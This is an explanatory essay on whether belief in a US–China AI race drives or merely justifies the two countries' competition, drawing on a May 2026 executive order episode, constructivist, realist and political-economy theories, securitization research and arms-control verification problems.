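# Do beliefs about an AI race drive US–China competition, or do they justify it?

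## What is the disagreement about?

Many American officials and company heads describe the United States and China as racing to build the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems. In this view, whoever gets there first may gain a lasting advantage. Some scholars think this belief creates much of the rivalry, because governments act on it. Others think power politics or the money at stake would produce the same rivalry anyway, and that people only use talk of a race to justify it in public.

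The "race belief" is the belief that the United States and China are competing to reach a level of AI that would give the first to reach it a large and lasting advantage. The "race story" is that claim as made publicly in speeches, reports, advertisements and lobbying, whether or not the speaker believes it.

### A signing called off in May 2026

President Donald Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on the afternoon of 21 May 2026. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the invited company heads were already in the air. Trump told reporters that the order "gets in the way", giving as his reason that "we're leading China, we're leading everybody". Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, found little that was binding in a leaked draft. Most of it directed federal agencies to strengthen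 their own computer defences. One section invited AI developers to show the government their strongest models before release, and explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reported that the scheme provided for up to 90 days of early access and that two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, favoured it.

Other explanations soon appeared. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser until March, called the president that morning. According to Frazier and Rozenshtein, Sacks reportedly passed on a fear that voluntary review would turn into licensing, slow American companies and give China the lead. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies build advanced models, also spoke to Trump. A source quoted in Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) said Trump "just hates regulation". Nextgov's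 *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) raised another possibility, that several chief executives could not attend the ceremony.

Would Trump have signed that afternoon if neither he nor the callers had believed in an AI race with China? If a dislike of regulation or the missing guests decided the matter, he still would not have signed. If fear of losing a lead over China was the deciding factor, he would have. The remark to reporters is compatible with all three explanations.

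Trump signed the order after all on 2 June. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the text nearly identical to the leaked draft, though under the final version, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the government gets a model at most 30 days before other trusted partners do. In September Trump was still telling reporters that "whoever wins AI wins", according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). So the race belief, if Trump held it, did not by itself rule out the order. It may have delayed the signing, shortened the review, or had no effect.

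### The technology

Companies train today's AI systems on huge amounts of data, using specialised processors called AI chips that are housed in data centres. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. American export controls limit the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and of the machines that make them. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Anthropic's Mythos was one in the spring of 2026, and its skill at cyberattacks led officials to draft the May order.

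In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence would be far more capable, perhaps as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. In a 2023 survey they cite, 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimated timelines have shortened considerably since then, and a few researchers maintain that AGI has already arrived. Some expect AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence, because capable AI can do AI research, and better AI would then do that research faster. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion.

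### What people mean by "race"

The word runs together three claims that need separating.

General technological rivalry is the most modest of them. Two countries each want the stronger AI industry, the larger share of world markets and the more useful military applications. Much official American language fits this description. The White House's *AI Action Plan* speaks of a race for "global dominance", but the prize it describes is the largest AI ecosystem, which brings the power to set global standards and "broad economic and security benefits". A country can do well or badly in that competition for decades. Katzke and Futerman judged in *The Manhattan Trap* (December 2024) that preserving a general technological lead over China was still the dominant aim in American politics, which they distinguished from a race to superintelligence.

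A race to AGI has a narrower goal, to reach a particular level of capability before anyone else. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) say that an actor is racing if its decisions about frontier AI are "primarily driven" by the goal of getting to AGI sooner than others. By that definition, whether the United States is racing depends partly on its motives. A government that removed regulation purely to please donors would not be racing to AGI, even if AGI came sooner as a result.

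Describing the race as one for decisive strategic advantage adds the claim that the winner will gain a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, militarily or economically. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the expectation that superintelligence will confer such a lead the "dominance doctrine". On this view, once AI does most AI research, the leader's systems would improve fastest, so even a small lead would widen until nobody could close it. The leader would then use the same systems for weapons research and become able to disarm its opponents easily.

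Katzke and Futerman argue that AI would give one country a decisive military advantage only if its capability jumped very fast, since a gradual rise would leave rivals time to build their own systems and keep rough parity, much as countries did when industrial technologies spread. The new systems would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence. The writer Dan Wang, quoted at length in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, accepts that AI matters enormously and that the two countries are competing over it, but doubts that either will gain a decisive advantage. Wang says that Chinese developers are behind, though not by years, and that the United States could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb either.

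Wang's position shows why evidence of rivalry is not evidence of a race for decisive advantage. Someone who shares Wang's view would still want the United States to build power stations, revive manufacturing and get companies using AI. A new data centre, a subsidy or a boast about American leadership is therefore about as likely under ordinary rivalry as under a contest for world domination. To tell the two apart, observers need evidence that is clearly more likely under one than the other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the related point that the word "race" implies a finishing line, and that nobody speaks of a GDP race.

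They also list what a believer in racing has to assume: that AGI is feasible soon, that controlling it while competitors do not gives a decisive advantage, that national security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage, and that some other country is racing or likely to. Countries can be rivals without holding any of these assumptions, but the belief in a race depends on nearly all of them. Whether the assumptions are true doesn't settle whether they influence policy, since governments can act on false beliefs and ignore true ones.

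### What needs explaining

"Competition" covers several kinds of conduct, which may have different causes.

- Chip export controls. American governments have restricted sales to China, but they have also loosened the rules repeatedly. Rendall and colleagues give the example of Nvidia's H200 chips, which the company may now ship to China under certain conditions. They take this as a sign that Washington has not consistently behaved as if it were racing. An explanation has to cover the loosening too.
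- The scale of private investment. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) connects projects such as Stargate, a $500 billion American infrastructure initiative, to the claim that the country must stay competitive in the AI race. Investors may also simply expect to make money.
- Military spending on AI. Armed forces have uses for drones, cyber tools and missile defence that would justify buying them even if AGI never came.
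- Resistance to regulation. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development in September 2026, and Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed, Trump answered the next day that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there. A general dislike of rules would have produced much the same answer.
- Reluctance to make international agreements. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the arms-race story reduces international initiatives to "toothless statements of principle". Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, thought serious global cooperation unlikely before a major incident. Mistrust between the two governments, or the difficulty of checking whether the other side complies, could have the same effect.

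The race belief might therefore explain a great deal about one policy and nothing about another. The race story can also help one of a company's interests and hurt another. For example, a chip maker may want light regulation at home, which the story supports, and free sales to China, which it undermines.

### Driving and rationalizing

The belief that the US and China are in an AI race drives a policy if officials with the same interests would choose a different policy without that belief. If they would choose the same policy anyway but still cite the race as their reason, they are using the belief to rationalize it.

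The clarity of the test depends on what replaces the race belief. A better replacement is something like Wang's view, in which AI is important and China is a serious competitor but no one wins for good, rather than a Washington with no worries about China at all. Removing every worry would also remove decades of disputes over trade and Taiwan, and almost any policy would look different. The answer can also be a matter of degree. For example, the race belief might cut a review period from 90 days to 30 without deciding whether there should be a review.

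Belief and interest can also each be enough to prompt an action. According to Kahn, Sacks thinks both that regulation would hurt American technology companies and that the country is in a potentially existential race with China. Either conviction alone might have prompted the telephone call. If so, neither drove it by the definition above, which sounds odd because together they plainly did. Such cases are common enough in politics that failing the test should not count as proof that a belief had no effect.

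People often confuse this question with whether the person telling the race story means it. A sincere belief can have little effect on policy, and a story told insincerely can still affect it. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. There is no particular reason to doubt that the commissioners meant it. Yet Katzke and Futerman observed a month later that the view behind the proposal, though gaining ground, had not significantly influenced military or industrial policy. A month is a short time, and the view may have had more influence afterwards.

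In a hypothetical opposite case, a company head privately thinks China is far behind and wants only to avoid delaying a product's release, but tells a president that a new rule will hand China the lead. The president believes it and drops the rule. Although the company head was insincere, the race belief still drove the decision, because the president held it and would have acted differently without it. Nothing in the reporting on the May order shows that any of the callers behaved this way. Rendall and colleagues think that some people who tell the race story probably believe it, while others may be exaggerating the threat on purpose. Even knowing who was sincere would not show whose belief led to the decision.

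### Three explanations

Constructivism is the theory that shared ideas shape what states see as threats and interests, so rivalry depends partly on how states understand each other. A constructivist would study how American speakers came to describe Chinese AI as a danger to national survival, and what measures that description made possible. Scholars use the term securitization for presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures become acceptable. The process can reinforce itself. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is currently racing to superintelligence, but they warn that it may feel compelled to if the race story becomes widely believed. If the constructivist explanation is right, a different understanding of the situation would have led to different policies, perhaps in both Washington and Beijing.

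Realists start from the premise that no authority above states can protect them, so each government must look after its own security without being sure what a rival will do with new power. AI promises economic and military strength, so the United States and China will compete over it whatever their leaders say about each other's character. Neither has to want conquest, because in a security dilemma the steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe and prompt it to respond. In their view, the competition does not depend on anyone telling the race story, though governments must at least recognise that the technology matters. Katzke and Futerman note that a state unaware of what superintelligence could do would have no motive to race for it.

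A political-economy account explains policy by what firms, agencies and politicians expect to gain from it. Companies may lobby for fewer rules or for public support for their data centres. Agencies want authority, and Kahn reports that the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies quarrelled over which of them would test models under the May order. In one version of this account, the race story makes no difference to policy, because the people who use it would find another argument for the same policies if it lost its appeal. In another version, the story matters because those who stand to gain must persuade officials and voters who do not stand to gain. Their interests explain why they tell the story, and their audience's belief in it helps to explain why the policy passes.

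## How could a story about an AI race create one?

The constructivist explanation requires some way for a mistaken belief to become true. The American sociologist Robert K. Merton described one in 1948 and called it the self-fulfilling prophecy. It starts with "a false definition of the situation" (Merton, quoted in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, 2009). People act on it, and their actions make it true.

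Merton illustrated the idea with an invented bank. The bank is sound, but a rumour spreads that it cannot pay its depositors. No bank keeps all its deposits in cash, so if enough people believe the rumour and try to withdraw their money, the bank fails. Those who believed the rumour can then cite the failure as proof that they were right.

Merton mainly applied the idea to racial discrimination, which is closer to the AI case than the bank failure is. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions on the grounds that Black workers broke strikes. With few other jobs open to them, some of the excluded workers replaced strikers, which seemed to prove the unionists right. Unlike the depositors, whose shared belief makes the bank fail, these workers did not need to share the unionists' belief, because it had already narrowed their choices.

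China could enter a race because its leaders come to think, as some Americans do, that whoever reaches superintelligence first will dominate everyone else. It could also enter one if its leaders dismiss that idea but spend heavily on chips and models because American export controls left them little alternative.

If both governments act on the belief that they are in an AI race, the competition becomes real. But whether the winner gains a lasting advantage depends on how the technology works. Believing that superintelligence could disarm a nuclear-armed state, for example, does not give it that power. The two countries could therefore end up racing for an advantage that winning would not give them.

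### Fear between states

Wendt (1992) made a related argument in *Anarchy is what States Make of it*. He rejected the realist claim that states must compete because they live in anarchy, with no authority above them. He wrote, "Self-help and power politics are institutions, not essential features, of anarchy" (quoted in Wikipedia's article *Anarchy Is What States Make of It*). By "institutions" he meant settled sets of practices and expectations.

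States acquire these expectations by dealing with each other. One government makes a move, and the other interprets it and responds. After enough rounds, each has a fixed idea of the other as a friend or an enemy and interprets new moves accordingly. During the Cold War, Soviet missiles worried Washington more than British ones did, although both could have destroyed American cities. On this view, whether a large new data centre in China alarms Americans depends on what they already think China is doing.

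Copeland (2000), in *The Constructivist Challenge to Structural Realism*, objected that Wendt, in a later book, neglects uncertainty. A government may be on good terms with another today without knowing what the other will want in ten years. The objection is especially strong for AI because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, AI cannot be counted like planes or missiles, and current measures of its capabilities are often wrong. Governments that cannot tell how strong a rival is may prepare for the worst even without a story about a race.

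### Making AI a matter of survival

Securitization theory, set out by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde in a 1998 book, describes how a belief about a threat turns into government action. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) summarises its parts. Someone with standing (the securitizing actor) tells an audience that a danger threatens the survival of something they value (the referent object), and that ordinary politics is too slow to deal with it. If the audience agrees, measures that would have been hard to defend become acceptable. In the AI case, a congressional commission might say that Chinese superintelligence threatens the survival of the United States, and call for an exceptional measure, a crash programme to build superintelligence first.

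Securitization theory can apply even when the danger is real. Presenting an issue as a threat securitizes it only if the audience accepts the claim. If a commission recommends a crash programme and Congress does nothing, the commission has tried to securitize the issue but has not succeeded.

Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, applies the theory to AI companies. Werner says that in the two years before August 2024, the leading developers and their investors went from talking about benefits for all humanity to talking about a contest between nations. American executives were addressing American regulators, but Werner points out that officials in Beijing can also read the articles. If Chinese leaders accepted that falling behind meant permanent subjugation, they would have reason either to catch up by any means or to stop American development, for example by moving against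 Taiwan, where the chips come from. Werner infers this from incentives and cites no Chinese official who drew that conclusion.

Treating AI as a security matter does not have to lead to a race. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of a government that makes companies guard their model weights, the numbers that encode a trained system, so that China cannot copy them. The same precautions would keep the weights from terrorists. A government afraid of AI-designed biological weapons might require safeguards that protect other countries too. The risk of a race depends largely on whether speakers name the technology or the rival as the danger.

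### A chain with four links

Put together, these ideas give a sequence that can fail at any of four points.

1. Americans believe that China is racing to AGI or superintelligence when it is not, or not yet. If China was already racing, the belief was simply correct and the story described a race that existed anyway.
2. The American government acts because of the belief. If it would have done the same anyway, the link breaks.
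3. Chinese leaders notice the action, or the talk, and take it as an attempt to dominate them. They might instead dismiss the talk as salesmanship, or see the export controls as another round in a trade dispute.
4. China responds by trying to get to AGI first, which makes the American belief truer. It might lack the chips, or choose a different answer, such as spreading existing AI through its factories or proposing joint safety rules.

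Even if each link is fairly likely, the whole chain may not be. If each of the four links has an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, there is about a 41% chance that all four hold. If the chain broke in its second half, the constructivist explanation would still be partly right, because the belief would have changed American policy even though it hadn't drawn China into a race.

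The first two links have a precedent. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (Heeks and He, 2024), a review of the academic literature, quotes a reminder that inflated estimates of Soviet strength led American officials to make policy around a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap", neither of which existed.

Werner's evidence for the later links is weaker. After the United States restricted chip sales, China limited exports of gallium and germanium, which chip makers need, and in May 2024 it announced a $47.5 billion fund for its semiconductor industry. Chinese leaders had plainly noticed the controls, but a country cut off from advanced chips would want its own whether or not it cared about AGI. The fund was also the third such state-led round in a decade, so China's policy of funding the industry is older than the American controls on AI chips.

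Observers in Washington could also mistake rapid Chinese progress for confirmation that China is racing. Arbel and Tokson, writing in Lawfare in May 2026, point out that AI knowledge is "leaky": competitors copy new methods quickly, so an American company that pulls ahead often brings its rivals along. Chinese models could therefore improve rapidly without any decision in Beijing to race.

If every step in the chain does happen, the chain starts again. Werner describes a feedback loop in which each side's efforts justify the other's. After a few rounds, the two countries would look much as they would have if both had been racing from the start, and only the order of events could show that the belief came first.

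### How the American claim grew

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, created to advise Congress and the president, published its final report in March 2021. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. The commission warned that China meant to overtake the United States as the world's leader in AI within a decade, and Heeks and He note its emphasis on the military threat. In the commission's account, the two countries were competing for leadership in a technology with many uses. It considered falling behind dangerous, but did not describe a point at which one side would win for good.

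The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen went further, writing in an essay against AI safety regulation that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance" (quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*).

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out the full argument that superintelligence could give a country a decisive military advantage, in his essay series Situational Awareness. He argued that superintelligence would amount to billions of automated scientists, who could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compared this to the Gulf War of 1991, in which American-led forces with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed much of the Iraqi army in a ground war of 100 hours. In his view, a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could matter as much, and in a fast intelligence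 explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive". The leader might even be able to find and destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before they could be used.

The essay's discussion of China matches the first link almost word for word. Aschenbrenner describes what will happen "once the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] wakes up to AGI", so he does not assume that it had already done so. He still advises assuming a full Chinese effort in advance. A constructivist would see this as recommending a premature belief as a basis for policy.

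Aschenbrenner, however, expects Chinese leaders to see for themselves what is at stake as AI starts to automate software engineering and companies spend a trillion dollars on a single computing cluster. If he is right, China would begin racing even if no American talked about a race, and the story would at most make it start sooner.

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an official advisory body, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The recommendation rests on the assumption that reaching AGI first is valuable. It came within six months of Aschenbrenner's essay and closely resembles what the essay proposed, but the order of publication does not show that the commissioners got the idea there.

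The Trump administration's AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* describes it as promising overwhelming economic, military and geopolitical advantages to whichever country achieves dominance, in a contest with "a single finish line and a single victor". The prize named in the plan, the largest AI ecosystem, is less dramatic. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, and Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI policy, also wrote in The Wire China that the administration seemed more sceptical of AGI than its predecessor and more concerned with keeping American chips and software dominant abroad.

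The claim was strongest in the two texts from 2024, written by an essayist and an advisory commission, neither of whom could set policy. The White House later adopted the language of winning but was vaguer about what there was to win. The 2024 texts came too late to explain the first controls on AI chips, which date from October 2022. If belief in a race influenced those controls, officials must already have held some version of it.

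### Research on the race story

Warnings about the story are older than any of these texts. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) considered the risks of race rhetoric as well as those of an actual race, including cutting corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict. Their short paper is conceptual and does not test these claims. It also says that the rhetoric reflected real changes, since companies were competing for scarce researchers and China had announced its ambition to lead the world in AI. A year later, an essay in Foreign Affairs (2019) argued that the perception of a race was a greater danger than falling behind in it, because it would prompt everyone to deploy unsafe systems. These authors deserve some credit for warning of this early. But ordinary commercial competition also leads companies to cut corners, so seeing them do so would not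 confirm the theory.

Ó hÉigeartaigh took the argument much further in "The Most Dangerous Fiction", a chapter in a 2026 collection. Rendall and colleagues quote its conclusion that the narrative of a China locked in a race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". This is a claim about both the story's origin and China's actions. Amadori and colleagues quote a passage making the same case, that "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win" and that the existing race to AGI is mainly between American companies.

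In their Wire China article, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke call the race to AGI a fiction, though they consider competition between the two countries inevitable for now. They cite Chinese policy documents, influential advisers' doubts that AGI is close, and the lack of any visible Manhattan-type project. This is good evidence of what Beijing has told its own officials and companies to do, but weak evidence against a secret programme. It also goes out of date, so even if the story was a fiction in 2025, it may no longer be one.

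Kerry McInerney's *Yellow Techno-Peril* asks why Americans find the story so easy to believe. Drawing on Asian American and Asian diaspora studies, McInerney argues that it repeats two older ideas: the "clash of civilizations", which presents China and the West as opposed by nature, and the European and American fear of being overrun by Asia. Someone who already thinks in these terms needs little evidence to believe that China is racing, and may not consider cooperation possible. This would help explain how the first link could hold on thin evidence. But McInerney is interpreting rhetoric, which doesn't establish how many policymakers think this way, or how many would have judged China's technology differently if they did not.

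Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells looked for two ways of treating AI as a security issue in 25 "speech acts", which were documents and statements from American government bodies, technical organizations and experts, and the press. In one approach, speakers name an enemy and call for urgent, exceptional measures. In the other, they describe diffuse risks that officials can manage with rules and monitoring. The researchers used text-analysis software to mark passages with 30 codes, such as "threat" or "regulation", and counted how often each code appeared and which ones appeared together.

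Both ways of describing AI appeared in US government documents. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mostly used the language of risk, with 20.3% of its coded passages about regulation and 1.6% about militarization. In a National Security Commission text, which the study dates to 2019, the figures were 3.3% and 10.7%, and the authors counted 696 references to China. Two of the 25 texts did not treat AI as a security issue. Technical experts usually described a danger to all humanity, though Aschenbrenner was an exception.

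The authors looked for government reports that discussed AI together with national security, technological risk or emerging threats, so "security" was predictably the most common code, with 1,367 uses. Twenty-five texts cannot represent everything American officials said, and the corpus ends before the AI Action Plan. The contrast between institutions is more informative than the totals, because it shows that there was no single American story even in Washington.

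Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, connect the story to the theory of arms races. They see no sign yet of the secrecy and technology controls that surrounded nuclear weapons, and they compare today's lobbying with earlier cases in which groups with inside knowledge and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat. Their paper also gives a reason to doubt that the story could create a race. Superintelligence remains theoretical, and they expect policymakers without direct experience of it to dismiss it as science fiction, in which case officials in Washington and Beijing will not race towards it.

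Heeks and He report an argument by the political scientist Jinghan Zeng that China's central government presents AI as a security matter to mobilise local governments, companies and the public. Zeng also argues that the American and Chinese versions of this message reinforce each other, which is roughly what the third link requires. On his account, Chinese leaders also have a domestic reason for such talk, which they would have had anyway.

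### Do words change decisions?

Almost all of this work examines what people said, but officials' talk of a race does not show that they decided anything because of it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes a statement in which Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a hearing in 2025, said that America should outrace China and "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Cruz may have feared China, or he may have disliked European-style regulation and picked the argument most likely to persuade, and his statement would be the same in either case.

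*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) finds that the United States, the European Union and China all talk about AI as a serious threat but govern it differently. The Chinese state, for example, treats AI threats as challenges to social stability and national development and responds with comprehensive regulation. If similar talk goes with such different policies, talk alone cannot determine policy. But the comparison concerns AI as a threat in general, and a story specifically about losing a race might have more uniform effects.

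Constructivists reply that the effect comes earlier, because language has already settled which options officials regard as reasonable by the time they choose. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) uses the scholar Sheila Jasanoff's term "sociotechnical imaginaries" for shared visions of the future that shape agendas, funding and regulation. An anthology from the Bennett School of Public Policy in Cambridge (2026) similarly argues that the race framing is powerful because it can narrow political choices and so become self-fulfilling, whether or not it is accurate.

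The leaked draft of the executive order that Trump postponed in May 2026 had ruled out mandatory licensing before anyone telephoned the president. Perhaps the drafters never considered licensing because they assumed that a country in a race could not risk it. If so, the belief would have shaped the policy before the argument began, and even a complete record of the telephone calls would not reveal its influence. But drafters who simply disliked licensing would also have left it out. Looking at how the same officials treat licensing in industries where nobody talks about racing China could help distinguish the two explanations.

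Some of the counts by Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells fit the constructivist reply. American speakers' passages about risk overlapped with passages about regulation 66 times, while their passages about an adversary did so once. They talked about risk roughly four and a half times as often as about an adversary, but that explains only a small part of the difference.

The direction of influence is less clear. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think an institution's structure and mandate shape the language it uses. A defence commission, for example, speaks of enemies because defence is its job. They also consider whether the language followed the party in power, with more talk of threats under Trump and more talk of risks under Biden, but find the evidence inconclusive. Either explanation would make the language partly a result of the speaker's mandate or party. Race talk also did not rule out regulation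 altogether. More than two years after the National Security Commission's final report, Biden's 2023 order required companies developing models above a certain threshold to report on their training and test results.

Officials' private remarks are somewhat better evidence than their public statements. Amadori and colleagues quote journalists who spoke on background with Biden's senior officials and found them blunter in private than in public. The journalists wrote that every move was calculated "to keep China from beating us to the AI ...". Officials who brief reporters are still trying to make an impression, but if the race had been only a public excuse, we would expect them to mention it less in private.

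## Would the United States and China compete over AI without the story?

Realists would not be surprised that Biden's officials talked about beating China in private as well as in public. In realist theory, a rival's growing power is frightening enough without a story about it. This conclusion rests on three premises.

The first is anarchy, the absence of any authority above states. If China broke an agreement on AI, the United States could protest or retaliate, but nobody could make China comply. Jervis (1978) argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that anarchy can leave every state worse off, even if all of them would be content to keep things as they are.

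The second is the uncertainty about intentions that Copeland accused Wendt of neglecting. As Jervis put it, even well-meaning leaders "cannot bind themselves and their successors to the same path". Friendly gestures do not necessarily reduce this uncertainty. China has shown interest in arms control for AI, and a commentary from NIPP, an American security think tank, lists among the reasons for that interest that "Beijing intends to cheat". A Chinese government that sincerely wanted limits would struggle to convince anyone who holds this view.

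The last premise is that technology brings power. AI can help commanders combine information from many sensors and choose targets faster. It may also raise productivity across the economy, and a richer country can buy more of almost everything, including weapons. *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis, suggests that the economic gains may matter more in the long run.

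If all this is right, neither government can safely ignore the other's progress in AI, whatever anyone says about a race. The argument doesn't involve AGI or a finishing line, so it gives a reason to compete without settling how hard to compete or how large a lead would be enough. Drexel, in *Promethean Rivalry*, calls the competition unavoidable and concludes that the United States should extend its lead as far as it can, since even near-equality with an uncooperative China would be dangerous. Many realists would agree that competition is unavoidable but dispute that the United States needs the largest lead it can get.

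### How much power is enough?

Kenneth Waltz gave realism its structural form in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He explained rivalry by the absence of any authority above states and the distribution of power among them, leaving aside human nature and types of government. As John Mearsheimer points out in *Reckless States and Realism*, Waltz did not assume that states act sensibly. He thought they often ignore the balance of power and that the system punishes them when they do. This makes the theory hard to test on a single decision, because it fits both a United States that spends heavily on AI and one that neglects AI and later suffers for it.

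Mearsheimer's own version, offensive realism, makes stronger predictions. According to Inventaire's entry on his 2001 book, *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics*, he assumes anarchy, uncertainty about intentions and the wish to survive, and also that every great power has some ability to attack the others and that states pursue their goals rationally. He concludes that states will keep accumulating power, because the strongest state is the safest. The National Interest's *The Best Defense* calls realists of this kind "maximizers" and calls defensive realists, who think states can settle for enough power, "satisficers".

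Mearsheimer's Foreign Affairs essay on the two countries, "The Inevitable Rivalry" (listed in Mearsheimer 2024), appeared in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT, so he predicted a contest without the present excitement about AGI. Snyder (2002), in *Mearsheimer's World*, praised Mearsheimer's theory as a major advance but objected that it gives little or no room to institutions and domestic politics. That is a serious gap for AI, because private companies build the technology and argue with officials about who may buy it.

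Defensive realists such as Jervis and Charles Glaser think that a state can make itself less safe by seeking too much power, because others will respond. Jervis's main example is the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet big enough to protect its shipping, but any fleet that could do this could also cut off Germany's trade and colonies. The British complained that Germany's new navy could only be meant for attack, and often overlooked the threat their own navy posed to Germany. In *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, Glaser credits Jervis with explaining how states with compatible goals can still compete and even go to war.

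### What a government thinks losing would cost

Jervis illustrates the problem with a story from Rousseau. Hunters who work together can catch a stag and eat well. If one of them runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. All of them would rather have the stag, but a hunter who doesn't trust the others to stay will chase the rabbit.

Suppose two governments can each hold back on AI or push ahead. Each values both holding back at 4, pushing ahead alone at 3, both pushing ahead at 2, and holding back alone at 1. If one government thinks the other will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) and pushing ahead is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Holding back is better when *p* is above 50%.

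Suppose this government comes to believe that whoever falls behind will be at the winner's mercy. That belief lowers the value of holding back alone from 1 to −7, so restraint now makes sense only if *p* is above 90%. The numbers are invented, but they show that a government can go from restraint to racing without any change in its rival or in the international system.

The race belief can also turn a stag hunt into a Prisoner's Dilemma. If a government thinks that winning alone would be even better than mutual restraint, pushing ahead is its best choice whatever the other side does, at least if the game is played only once.

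American officials had a similar argument about the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive even if the Soviet Union got ahead. Advocates replied that if the Russians got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain" (quoted by Jervis). Both groups faced the same rival in the same anarchic world, but they disagreed about how dangerous it would be to come second.

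Jervis accepted that such judgements can be wrong. "Decision makers act in terms of the vulnerability they feel," he wrote, and this can differ from their actual situation. So in his version of realism, the belief in a race could intensify competition between the United States and China, though they would compete without it. The belief matters less in Mearsheimer's version, because he expects great powers to seek all the power they can get anyway.

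### Why AI makes the dilemma worse

Jervis thought the security dilemma was mildest where defence is easier than attack and where states can tell each other's defensive preparations from offensive ones. The second condition is hard to meet with AI, because it is often unclear whether a system is military at all. A satellite photograph of a data centre won't show whether its chips are running a shopping assistant or planning air strikes. Counting the chips doesn't reveal how good the models are either, which adds to the difficulty of measurement that Rendall and colleagues describe.

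Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, examined 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. For each, they assessed how easily outsiders could tell military from civilian uses, and how widely the armed forces and the economy used it. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But nuclear technology has few uses, so inspectors can visit a reactor without learning much about the rest of the country's military. That helps explain why many states have accepted inspections.

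Satellites were a harder case. During the Cold War, American and Soviet negotiators tried several times to limit anti-satellite weapons. By the 1970s outsiders could no longer easily distinguish peaceful satellites from weapons, and both countries used space systems for many purposes. American officials wanted inspections but feared what Soviet inspectors would learn, and the talks failed. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination of hard-to-identify weapons and risky inspections a "dead zone" for arms control, and they expect AI to fall into it. The only sign of an AI system's military purpose may be deep in its code, and a government that showed that code to a rival might reveal much else.

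This is a reason, independent of race talk, for the lack of an AI treaty. Two governments could both want limits and still not find an inspection scheme they could both tolerate. Vaynman and Volpe do not claim that technology alone decides the matter. They suggest that states agree on behaviour instead, since they can observe its effects, but states would then discover a violation only after the damage was done.

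Each side's precautions can also alarm the other. Foreign Affairs' *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes American technology controls and China's response as a snowball effect, and warns that a cornered China may look for leverage elsewhere, including in the Taiwan Strait. But export controls don't fit this security dilemma neatly. Kot observes that scholars disagree about whether the controls are defensive, because they keep sensitive technology at home, or offensive, because they hold back another country's industry.

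### Rivalry before the talk of AGI

Some of the best evidence for realism comes from decades before anyone in government worried about AGI. After China entered the Korean War, the United States cut off all trade with it, and by 1952 Western controls on China were stricter than those on the Soviet Union. President Nixon lifted the ban on non-strategic exports in 1971, while Mao Zedong was still in power. In the 1980s the United States sold China torpedoes, artillery-locating radar and equipment for making shells, and helped it modernise fighter jets. Kot quotes a former American official as saying that the loosening of export controls in those years "was overwhelmingly strategic". China was still a Communist state, but the United States wanted it as a counterweight to the Soviet Union.

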